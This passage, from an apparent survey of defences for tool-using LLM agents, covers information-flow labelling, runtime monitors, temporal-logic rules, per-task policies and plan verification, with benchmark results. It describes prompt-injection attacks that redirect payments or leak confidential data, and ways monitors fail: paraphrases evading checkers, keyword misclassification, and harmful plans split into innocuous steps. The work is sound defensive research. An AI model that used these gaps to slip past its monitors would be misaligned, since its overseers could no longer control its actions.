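With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items across eight kinds of attack. When outsiders disguised their requests as ordinary shared work, FlowSeal leaked 0.5%, compared with 52.2% for an earlier defence that relied on instructions to the agent. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal and 75.9% with the best of the five earlier defences. In a smaller trial on real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was zero with FlowSeal and 34.7% with an existing privacy checker.

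Much of this depends on the content checker. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the agent completed no harmless tasks. When they let all those messages through, leakage rose to 24.9%. Their proof that protected data cannot reach an outsider excludes cases where the checker errs, which they report happens mainly with paraphrases. FIDES avoids these errors by labelling everything the model writes, but causes more wrongful blocks. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, and they wrongly state that the model, rather than ordinary code, performs its policy checks.

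FlowSeal also often fails to release data that the owner is happy to share. In a test where the owner would always consent, it delivered 32.7% of the requested items, while four earlier defences delivered between 61% and 86%. Agents under FlowSeal asked for consent less often, about 0.7 times per run versus roughly once under the others. In the running example, the client might wait a long time for delivery dates that the company would have been happy to send.

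### Influence that leaves no copied text

Information can also flow when nothing is copied. Denning's example is a single line of a program:

if a = 0 then b := 0

Suppose a program changes b if a is 0 and otherwise leaves b alone. Anyone who knows b's starting value can then look at b and tell whether a was 0, although the program never copied a into b. This works even when the assignment never runs, because an unchanged b means a was not 0. Denning called this an implicit flow, in contrast to the explicit flow of a copy. A compiler can find implicit flows because the programmer has written out every branch, but an agent makes its choices inside a model, where the branches are not written out.

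Suppose the confidential report recommends dropping the client, so the agent leaves the client out of its usual renewal offers. None of the report's words reach the client, but a client who expected an offer may guess the reason. Labeling outgoing messages cannot prevent this because the agent doesn't send the client a message.

FIDES deliberately excludes implicit flows. Its guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers the data that passes through calls but not what an observer infers from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues judged full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid every call with publicly visible effects after the agent had read anything secret. ChainCaps' guarantee also excludes implicit flows.

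*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tries to detect data flows from where an agent reads data to where it sends it. It examines the agent's records in three stages after a run ends.

1. It builds a graph that links each untrusted source to the later calls it might have affected. The links survive when the agent saves something to memory and reads it back in another session.
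2. For each sensitive call, it looks for traces of the source in the call's arguments. It checks for a unique marker added to the source, then for shared strings, and then for similar meaning.
3. If it finds no trace, it replaces the source with a neutral placeholder and asks a model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, it reports that the source influenced the call.

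Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent's model. In half of the scenarios, an untrusted source influenced a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these cases and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200 scenarios. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.928 out of 1, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. Of the 40 cases where the influence left no text behind, NeuroTaint found 37 and the baseline found 17.

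The baseline counts any route from an untrusted source to a sensitive call as influence, which produced 106 false alarms. This rule works poorly for auditing finished runs, but the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES as a means of prevention, where a cautious label is often safer. NeuroTaint's third stage also relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done, with no second run to confirm it. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the cases. Cai and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the stronger agent, which often avoided the sensitive call, but the benchmark still counted those scenarios as misses.

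The audit adds about a quarter of a second per run, but it comes too late to stop an email. It also starts from calls the agent has made, so it would have nothing to examine if the agent never sent a renewal offer.

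## Enforcing rules over the history of actions

Unlike NeuroTaint's audit, a monitor that works during the run can block an email before it is sent. To do so, it needs a rule about what the agent did earlier, such as "send nothing outside the company after reading a confidential file". Applying such a rule takes a record of the agent's calls but no labels on its data. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce.

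### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider's monitor watches a single run step by step and can intervene only by ending the run just before a forbidden step. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems are monitors of this kind. The monitor has no information about the program's later steps or about what the program would have done with other inputs, so it can enforce a rule only under three conditions.

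- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once the beginning of a run breaks the rule, no later step can repair the damage. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation stand in the hope of a repair.
- Every run that breaks the rule has broken it by some definite step. Otherwise the monitor would never have a reason to act.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property. Roughly, it requires that some particular bad thing never happens. More exactly, for every run σ that breaks the rule there is a step i such that

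σ[..i] followed by τ breaks the rule, for every continuation τ

where σ[..i] stands for the run's first i steps. Access control is a safety property, because the bad thing is a single call without the necessary right. A promise that every request will eventually get an answer is not one, because the answer could still come however long the customer has waited. In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor can prevent a seller from doing anything except provide the service after a customer pays, but it cannot make the seller provide it.

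Schneider writes these rules as security automata. An automaton has a set of states and moves between them as the program takes steps, and the monitor ends the run if the automaton has no move for the next step. His simplest example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, and needs two states. A version for the running example, in which an agent reads a confidential report and emails a summary to a client, looks like this:

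| State | Confidential read | Outside send | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (the starting state) | Allow, move to After | Allow, stay in Before | Allow, stay in Before |
| After | Allow, stay in After | Block | Allow, stay in After |

Reading the report moves the automaton to After. Writing the summary does not change that state, and the monitor blocks the email. Rewording the report does not avoid the block, because the automaton records only that the read took place. In the formula from *Agentao*, this rule would add a single bit to the runtime's state Σ. Meta's one-way switch, which removes an agent's ability to communicate when the agent moves from the internet to internal systems, follows the same pattern.

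The rule is crude, since after opening the report the agent cannot send the client a press release. It also depends on the definitions of "confidential read" and "outside send". Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition must include them all. The leaks from Notion's agents and Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that, for an agent, the definition would have to include web searches and requests to load images.

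Safety properties are easier to combine than noninterference, which McCullough found can fail when secure parts are joined. If two monitors watch the same run and each enforces its own safety property, together they enforce both. A company can therefore write many short rules and add new ones without re-examining the old, though the combined rules still guarantee only the properties that someone has written down.

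### Holding actions back, and events nobody can prevent

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than stop the run. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, so that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, so that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule.

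Suppose a company requires any agent that changes a customer's record to also log the reason. Between the change and the log entry, the run breaks the rule, but the next step could repair it, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor that can only stop runs would have to forbid the change. An edit automaton can hold the change back, let the agent continue as if it had gone through, and carry out both actions once the log entry arrives. Databases handle transactions similarly.

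Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce infinite renewal properties, rules under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its initial segments are acceptable. The result also requires that a computer can judge each finite run and that a program that does nothing counts as obedient. Infinite renewal properties include all safety properties and rules about completed transactions.

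The method fails when an action has to reach the outside world to have its effect. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and wait to see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to send the email for real. This limits the method for agents, which often need the result of one call to choose the next. A monitor could hold an email to a client until the end of a session, but it could not hold back a web search whose results the agent is waiting for.

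Monitors also observe some events they cannot prevent, such as a tick of the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes these from events a monitor can prevent.

- After a failed action, nobody may log in for three units of time. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or hurry the clock, but it can refuse the login, so it can enforce the rule.
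- Every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time. This is a safety property, because the violation is plain once the deadline has passed. But the passage of time causes the violation, and the monitor cannot stop time, so it cannot enforce the rule.

Schneider had already noticed that some safety properties are unenforceable for this reason. Basin and colleagues give an exact test for enforceability, which is roughly that the event that completes any violation must be one the monitor can prevent. They also found that a program can apply this test to rules written as regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in sequences, although it may take impractically long for large rules. No program can decide every case for rules written as context-free grammars, which can also describe nested patterns such as matching brackets.

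The distinction affects how a company should word its rules. Suppose a rule forbids clients from holding files that are currently confidential. If an agent emailed a file to a client last week and the legal department now reclassifies it as confidential, that breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent it. The monitor can enforce a rule that forbids the agent from sending a file after its reclassification, because it can block the agent from sending the file.

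### Why one run cannot show that nothing leaked

Noninterference compares what an outsider sees under different secrets, so even full control over a single run is not enough to check it. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain why in *Hyperproperties* by distinguishing two kinds of rule. A trace property, such as "no network write after a file read", is a set of acceptable runs, so anyone with the record of a run can check whether it belongs. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all of its possible runs. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs could have happened.

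Suppose an agent reads the confidential report and then emails the client, "We look forward to seeing you on Tuesday." If the agent would have sent this email whatever the report contained, the client learns nothing about the report. But if the agent would have cancelled the meeting after a bad report, the client learns from the email that the report was good. The trajectory is the same in both cases, so examining it cannot show whether the email revealed anything about the report.

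A tester who can compare runs can detect violations that no single run reveals. Clarkson and Schneider define k-safety hyperproperties as those whose violations can always be shown with at most k runs. For a system without randomness, two runs are enough to show that it leaks a secret. If the runs start out looking the same to an outsider and differ only in the secret, any later difference the outsider can see is a leak. Other rules need more runs. If a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across its runs, the evidence of a violation may be spread over k runs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that one can check a k-safety rule by checking an ordinary safety property of a single larger system made of k copies of the original.

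For an agent, this would mean repeating the task with a different report, in a simulation so that no real client receives two emails. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two different emails do not prove that the report caused the difference. Some versions of noninterference allow for randomness by requiring only that each public outcome remain possible with each secret. No finite number of runs can refute this requirement, because a missing combination might appear in the next run.

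Monitors meant to prevent information flow therefore enforce a different rule, which Schneider notes implies the absence of a flow but is not equivalent to it. The two-state automaton enforces such a rule. If "outside send" covers every effect that an outsider can observe, then everything the client sees happened before the agent opened the report and, leaving timing aside, cannot depend on the report's contents. But the monitor also blocks the Tuesday email even if it would have revealed nothing.

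Label tracking makes a similar substitution. A monitor can check the labels in FIDES on a single run because they depend only on what the agent has read and where the message is going. But the Tuesday email inherits the report's label, so FIDES blocks it even if the agent would have sent it whatever the report contained. This rule is stricter than noninterference for messages the agent sends, but less strict about what the agent reveals by its choice of calls, because it doesn't track implicit flows.

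### Standing rules and rules for one task

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a language and a monitor for rules about the order of tool calls. A developer writes the rules with terms such as Before, After, Forall and Exists. One of their rules protects a shop's customers from an agent that discusses an order with the wrong person. In words, it reads:

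*Before the agent looks up the details of any order, it must have looked up a user by email address. That lookup must have found somebody, the order must exist, and the order must belong to the person found.*

A list of permitted tools could not express this rule, because the shop wants its agent to look up orders. The rule connects the arguments of one call with the result of an earlier one. It also refers to the shop's records, since the conversation may not show who owns an order.

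Agent-C keeps a trace of every call, with its arguments, its result and the relevant records at that moment. When the model proposes a call, the software adds it to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas, and passes them to a solver, which checks whether the formulas can all be true together. If they cannot, the software blocks the call. With open models, the software can discard only the offending part of the output and have the model regenerate it. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so their models have to generate a whole new call. After a set number of failures, the software gives the model an error message.

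Rules that use After are harder to enforce, for the reason Schneider gave. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, the monitor cannot make the model close them. When the model tries to end the session, Agent-C checks whether any required actions are missing and reports an error if so.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. Open models averaged 37.8% conformance with no safeguards and 100% with Agent-C. They averaged 73.8% with DynaGuard, in which a second model judges the agent's output, and 82.3% with AgentSpec, which applies programmed rules.

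The perfect scores are expected, because the software refuses any call that breaks the formal rules. They do not show that the formal rules match the shop's written policy. The more informative result is that the agents did not become less useful. Sonnet 4.5 completed 75.2% of tasks with Agent-C and 71.8% without it, and GPT-5 completed 70.6% with it and 66.1% without it. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, which counts a task as a success only if the agent also followed the policy.

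Agent-C suits a shop, where the same rules apply to every customer. A general assistant has no fixed purpose. Sending money is right if the user has asked it to refund someone, but theft if the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so hostile text in an email or on a web page cannot influence the policy at this stage. If the user asks the assistant to refund the person who sent money last week, the policy requires it to list the transactions first. It may then send money only to a sender, and only in an amount, that appears in the past week's transactions.

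A Sapien policy is a regular expression over tool calls. It can require calls in a certain order, allow alternatives or repetition, and let two subtasks interleave. It can also store a call's result under a name and compare later arguments with it. Software turns the expression into an automaton that can be in several states at once. Suppose the task is to forward one company's invoice and answer a question from Bob, and both parts begin with an inbox search. The first search could belong to either part, so the monitor tracks both possibilities until a later call rules one out.

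Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", contain too little information for a full policy. The initial policy then permits the agent to fetch the list, and the model writes the rest after seeing it. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence the rest of the policy. If ordinary code cannot check something, such as whether an email is a faithful summary, the policy can include a yes-or-no question for a model. A wrong answer cannot permit a call that the rest of the policy forbids.

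To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and gets a favourable answer to every such question. They checked whether the policy still permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a plain list of permitted tools for each task.

| Test | Attacks ruled out by the list of tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
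|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on 20 tasks, four models | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks, and its attacks misuse tools that the tasks require, so a list of tools does badly there. The researchers used a hostile agent to search for permitted routes to each goal and judged the remaining cases by hand, so the figures are not proofs.

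The agents lost little usefulness under Sapien. They completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy, and on the 20 Toolathlon tasks they succeeded in 43 of 80 attempts, against 45 without a policy. The main drawback was that tasks took longer. On the full Toolathlon test, the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548, largely because the model spent 148 seconds writing the policy.

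More than four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on meaning, usually the content of a file or message that the agent was allowed to write. The leak in the running example is similar. The employee asks the agent to update the client, and nothing in that request shows that the company has barred one report, so a policy written from it would probably let the agent read internal files and then email the client. Tiffany and colleagues designed Sapien to hold an agent to its user's request, not to check whether the request itself is allowed. A company's own prohibition belongs among standing rules like those of Agent-C. Safety properties can be combined, so one agent could be subject to both those rules and a Sapien policy.

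### Five general rules on recorded runs

The rules in Agent-C fit a particular shop, and those in Sapien fit a particular task. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much a few general rules could catch. They converted runs recorded by other researchers into lists of events, then checked the lists with MonPoly, an existing monitor for rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events.

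Each of the five rules requires an approval earlier in the run before the agent may do one kind of thing:

- delete or cancel something
- switch off a protection
- pay or transfer money
- send or share data
- operate a device or change a setting

The rule on deletion is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The symbol □ means "at every point in the run", ∀a means "for every a", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". The software sorts tools into the five kinds by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in their names, and recognises approvals in the same way.

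The recordings came mainly from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, and from STAC, a set of 483 recorded chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless but the chain does harm. The rules flagged 347 of the STAC chains, or 71.8%. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, they flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, or 70.1%. They also raised an alarm on 36 of 123 harmless runs, a benign firing rate of 29.3%. With so few harmless runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%.

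At this rate, a company with 1,000 harmless runs a day would get nearly 300 false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking calls automatically. Depending on which of the 22 models in AgentDojo's recordings the agent used, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs.

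The rules were supposed to depend on history, but in these recordings they hardly did. The deletion rule raises an alarm when

destructive(a) ∧ ¬◆ approved(a)

that is, when the agent deletes something that nobody has approved. Every AgentDojo run contains one message from the user, at the start, so nobody has a chance to approve anything later, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools records an approval. The second half of the formula is therefore always true, and the rule shrinks to destructive(a), an alarm at every deletion. Only six of the 483 STAC chains contain a call that looks like an approval. A list of risky words would have produced nearly the same alarms without any temporal logic. (The recordings also lack times and other details that a fuller test would require.)

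Rules that flag every action of a risky type can't separate attacks from harmless actions of the same type. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where users often ask the agent to move money, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In its travel tasks, where agents seldom pay or send anything, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%.

The study also supports Schneider's warning about definitions. The first list of approval words included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack". Whenever an agent invited a user to Slack or removed one, the software recorded an approval and stopped raising alarms for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a similar mistake about tools that only read data raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%. Three other ways of sorting the tools gave detection rates of 69.0% to 79.9% on AgentDojo, and benign firing rates of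 26.0% to 43.9%.

Rules about actions also miss harm in what a text says, such as unsafe advice. Kekatos and colleagues applied the five rules to R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records in which much of the harm is of this kind. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, and 16.3% of the safe ones.

### Remembering known payees

Kekatos and colleagues improved the banking result by having the monitor store information from the run. They compare two runs with the same three calls, in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the supplier's account number appears among the past transactions. In the attacked run, the money goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The last call looks ordinary in both runs, which differ in what the agent found before it.

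The new rule raises an alarm only when

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p)

where p is a payee. A payee becomes known if the account number has appeared earlier in the run in a field for a sender or recipient, and a mention in ordinary prose does not count. (This is safe only if nobody can forge such a field.) A similar rule for email allows messages to people who have already appeared in a directory field, such as the participants in a calendar entry.

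| Rule, with GPT-4o | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer of money (banking) | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee (banking) | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any sending or sharing (workspace) | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown contact (workspace) | 39.2% | 10.9% |

For banking, remembering the payees removed nearly half of the false alarms but lowered the detection rate by about nine percentage points. The ratio of the detection rate to the benign firing rate, a simple measure of how well a rule discriminates, rose from 1.80 to 2.92. Most alarms would still be false. If one banking run in 100 were a successful attack, about 1.8% of the general rule's alarms and about 2.9% of the payee rule's would be correct.

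The two banking alarm rates for harmless runs rest on only 25 runs, 11 of which raised an alarm under the general rule and six under the payee rule. Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled 700 harmless banking runs from many models. Switching from the general rule to the payee rule removed alarms on 75 of these runs and added none. They report this as highly significant, but the payee rule can only remove alarms, so the size of the reduction is more informative than its direction. The alarm rate fell by about 11 percentage points in the pooled runs, compared with 20 for GPT-4o alone.

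The gain is also smaller when the new rules run alongside the other general rules, because a harmless run that no longer triggers the money rule may still trigger another. Across all four of AgentDojo's settings, adding both refinements reduced the share of harmless runs that triggered a rule from 29.0% to 24.2%, while the detection rate barely changed, from 69.9% to 69.4%.

Neither refinement would help in the running example. The email rule tracks known recipients, which protects against sending to strangers, but the client is a known contact, so the rule would let the confidential summary through. The two-state automaton would stop it because it tracks whether the agent has read confidential material.

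### How early the alarm came

An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes in time. Kekatos and colleagues recorded when the five general rules first raised one.

| First alarm | AgentDojo, 1,931 successful attacks | STAC, 483 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| Only at that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

In the AgentDojo runs with an early alarm, the median lead was one call. Early alarms are rare on STAC because the harmful step comes at the end of its chains. The 71.8% detection rate excludes seven chains whose only alarm came before the last step. An alarm at the last call can still be useful, because a monitor that checks calls before they run could block that call. Some of the early alarms may have been coincidental. A rule that flags every payment will also flag a bill the user wanted to pay, and that alarm counts as an early warning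 if an attack follows later in the run.

Because the runs were recordings, the study could not test what an agent does after a monitor blocks it. Sapien's tests on ordinary tasks give some indication. When Sapien refuses a call, it reports the failed condition to the agent. On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refusals led to a permitted call, mostly because the purpose of the task was to make the refused call, and the agent had no other way to complete it.

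## Checking the plan compared with checking each action

A monitor that refuses a call halfway through a task cannot undo the earlier calls. If an agent has already cancelled a traveller's old flight when the monitor refuses the new booking, the traveller has no flight. A plan check could catch the problem before the cancellation, but it has to judge calls before the agent makes them, and those calls may depend on results nobody has seen yet.

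### Before, during and after a run

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents, and distinguishes three times when a check can happen.

| Moment | What the check receives | What it can still prevent | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The whole intended plan | Any step, including irreversible ones | The results that tools will return, and any steps the agent adds later |
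| During the run | The next call with its real arguments, often with some history | The next call | The calls the agent has not yet proposed |
| After the run | The complete record | Nothing in that run, though people can repair damage and improve the rules | What the agent would have done with different data |

The check happens before the run in 15 of the 38 studies, during it in eight and afterwards in six. In the other nine, it has no set time. Most of the 15 need a finite workflow written in advance, which most agents do not have.

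Another survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), uses "pre-execution" differently. It applies the word to a check just before a single tool call, which Dantas and colleagues would count as a check during the run.

### One cancellation through a plan check

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that verifies an agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. In the paper's main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation.

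The airline's written policy first has to be turned into formal rules. A language model drafts them and people correct the draft, which took a few hours for each benchmark. The human review matters because models often produce rules that are well formed but wrong, and a plan that passes a wrong rule may still be unsafe. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations of planning problems were valid in form, but only 24.8% had the right meaning.

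One of the airline's rules requires the agent to check that the customer has not already flown before it cancels anything:

∀c: Cancel, ∃c′: NoFlown such that c′ ≺ c, reservation(c′) = reservation(c) and result(c′) = true

In words, every call c that cancels a reservation must come after a call c′ that looked up the same reservation and confirmed that none of its flights had been flown. The plan then goes through four steps.

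1. The model writes the plan as a short program with branches. Its first version looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if the answer is 24 hours or less. Otherwise it declines.
2. A program verifier examines every path through the plan. It checks that each call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can never get stuck, and that each complete path obeys every rule. The two branches here cover every possible booking time, so the plan cannot get stuck at that point.
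3. The path that ends in a cancellation has no check for flown flights. The verifier rejects the plan and reports which rule failed.
4. The model adds the missing check and submits the plan again. It has eight retries.

If the retries run out, Soteria normally goes ahead with the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it could not verify. In strict mode, it does not run such a plan.

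The verifier tracks data as well as the order of calls. Another rule requires the amount of a refund to come from the customer's reservation, so the verifier records which tools' results contributed to each value in the plan. A company could try to write a similar rule to keep a confidential report out of emails to clients. However, the verifier records only which tools a value came from, not which calls to those tools. If the same tool reads both confidential reports and press releases, the rule would have to treat them alike.

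### When a result changes the plan

Suppose the customer booked 26 hours ago. The plan already has a branch for this, so Soteria removes the cancellation from the remaining steps it shows the agent, and the agent declines. Nobody has to approve a new plan, because the verifier examined both branches at the start.

A new message from the customer leads to a new plan and a new verification, which makes conversations expensive. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80 under Soteria and $0.32 with no checks. On Toolathlon, where each task has a single request, Soteria was cheaper, at $0.43 compared with $0.97, probably because the plan helped the agent avoid some wasted steps.

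Results that the plan does not cover are harder to handle. If the agent's next call breaks a rule and the plan contains no alternative, the agent must decide what to do by itself, and only a monitor checks its later calls. If a tool contradicts its description, such as by reporting a successful cancellation while the reservation remains active, Soteria stops the run because its proof depends on the description being correct. Dantas and colleagues list verified replanning as an open problem in the field.

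In the running example, the agent might plan to search the company's files for recent documents about the client, summarise them and email the summary. People may not foresee that the results will include the confidential report. The plan can include a branch that leaves out confidential documents if the search tool returns each document's label. Without such a branch, the agent needs a new plan, and the model that writes it has now read the search results, including any instructions an attacker planted there. The company can still check the new plan against its own rules, but it can no longer assume that the plan reflects only what the employee asked for. CaMeL avoids this problem by fixing its program before any data arrives.

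### What a verified plan prevented

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, and its agents never broke a formal rule. This is expected, as with Agent-C's perfect scores, because Soteria also has a monitor that refuses any call that would break one. The researchers also ran a test on 50 airline tasks, adding the parts of the system one at a time, which shows more about the plan itself. AgentSpec and a similar system, Agent Behavioral Contracts, check rules during the run without a verified plan.

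| Setup | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks completed without a violation (GPT, Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan and no checks | 29 | 25 | 34%, 28% |
| AgentSpec | 8 | 14 | 50%, 36% |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 5 | 23 | 48%, 26% |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 | 44%, 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 | 46%, 32% |
| Verified plan with ready-made parts | 12 | 22 | 50%, 38% |
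| The same, plus Soteria's monitor | 0 | 0 | 60%, 62% |

Verification alone prevented few violations. Ready-made parts, which are procedures the verifier has already approved, such as a refund, made it much easier to write a valid plan. GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan on 65 of 68 attempts with them and 38 of 60 without them. But the agent still committed 12 violations when the monitor was off. Most of these probably happened because the agent departed from its plan, which Soteria normally treats as guidance. The strict mode allows only the calls in the plan, but it would also refuse a harmless request to look up a second reservation.

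He and colleagues did not test the monitor without a plan. The monitor alone would probably have prevented nearly all the violations, so the plan's main benefit may be that it helps agents finish their work. With Opus 4.6, agents completed 88% of the airline tasks under Soteria and 64% with no checks. On Toolathlon, agents completed fewer tasks under Soteria (18.6%) than with no checks (30.2%), but agents with no checks completed only 11.6% of the tasks without a violation.

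The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. A company's first set of rules would probably fit its tasks less well.

### Plans whose steps all pass

A planning model can divide an ordinary business request into steps that each look routine but together break company policy. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied 14 such requests in finance, information security and personnel work. A planning model, or "orchestrator", split each request into three subtasks for other agents. Two classifiers checked each subtask and allowed all 42, but the researchers counted 10 of the 14 plans as confirmed violations.

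Their plan-level check runs after the orchestrator has written the plan and before any agent starts work. It has two parts.

- Fixed rules follow data through the plan. They look for transfers to outside destinations, retrieval of more records than the task needs, automatic deployment without approval, and combinations of personal details that could identify someone.
- A language model from a different family than the orchestrator reads the whole plan. To call the plan unsafe, it has to quote the policy clause that the plan would break.

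Together, the two parts flagged all ten confirmed violations and none of the eight harmless plans. The perfect detection rate is circular, because a plan counted as a confirmed violation only if the language model had called it unsafe. The fixed rules alone flagged nine of the ten. This is better evidence, but the rules rely on keywords and could miss a plan worded differently. With only eight harmless plans tested, the true false positive rate could be as high as 37%.

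Ahad and colleagues suggest rejecting a plan automatically when the model's confidence is above 0.85 and sending borderline cases to a person. Only four of the ten violations scored above that threshold, so people would have had to review the other six.

The paper also claims to prove that no better classifier of single subtasks could solve the problem. The proof covers only cases in which every subtask has already passed, so it does not rule out a classifier that would have stopped one. The researchers also had a language model score subtasks one at a time against a policy rubric. In 12 of the 14 plans, at least one subtask scored 4 out of 5, the score they treated as a sign of a violation when judging whole plans. The same model raised false alarms on 36% of requests that complied with the policy, so it would be a poor filter. But the subtask scores suggest that the plan check did well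 partly because it used a more capable model, and not only because it could see all the steps.

### Checking an action with its real arguments

An action check has the advantage of applying to the call that will run. In *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026), ordinary software checks whether an action is valid before it takes effect, and may abstain if the evidence is unclear.

For shell commands, the software checks the grammar, whether the program exists and whether the program accepts the options given. Across 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms involved real options that the software had failed to find in a program's help text. When it abstained on the most ambiguous kind of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0%. The detection rate did not change, but only because the test contained no invalid options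 of that kind to miss.

Code edits show more clearly why the current state of a file matters. An agent may ask to replace lines 40 to 52, but if somebody has added a line near the top since the agent read the file, the edit will overwrite the wrong text without an error. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line caused 99.1% of edits specified by line number to damage the file in this way. A plan check could have approved all of them, since the line numbers were right when the agent read the file.

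Althoubi's remedy is to match the surrounding text and refuse the edit if the match is doubtful. With this rule, the software silently misplaced only one edit in 8,320 trials, but in files that had changed it applied just 51% of simple edits, compared with 98% under looser matching. Abstaining blocks a doubtful edit, whereas it lets a doubtful command run, perhaps with a warning.

These checks cover only whether an action is valid. Emailing a confidential summary to a client is a valid call, so catching it requires a check for harm.

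Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested such a check (*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, 2026). They studied "skills", reusable instructions for a type of task. Harmless skills helped agents with legitimate work but also made them more likely to take unsafe actions when a user asked for something harmful. The researchers added a guard, a language model that allows or blocks each tool call. It receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the call's full arguments and a description of the tool, but not the skill or the agent's reasoning. If the guard returns no clear answer, the call is blocked.

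The results below are for agents that used skills and ran on Qwen3-30B. Each pair of figures gives the rate without the guard, then with it.

| Benchmark | Harmful requests that led to an unsafe action | Harmful requests completed | Success on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household robots) | 86.7%, 44.0% | 52.7%, 28.7% | 70.3%, 67.6% |
| AgentHarm (online tools) | 30.7%, 6.9% | 13.9%, 2.0% | 79.0%, 71.9% |
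| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 66.2%, 20.0% | 55.4%, 3.1% | 60.0%, 52.3% |

The guard prevented between half and three-quarters of the unsafe runs but reduced the agents' success on harmless tasks by 4% to 13%. Part of that reduction occurs because a single refusal ends the run, so one false alarm fails the whole task, whereas Sapien's agents could often recover.

On LPS-Bench, agents with the guard completed 3.1% of the harmful requests but took at least one unsafe action on 20.0% of them. In many runs, then, the agent did some harm without achieving the user's goal. This supports checking plans early, at least where the first harmful step is irreversible and the plan would have revealed it.

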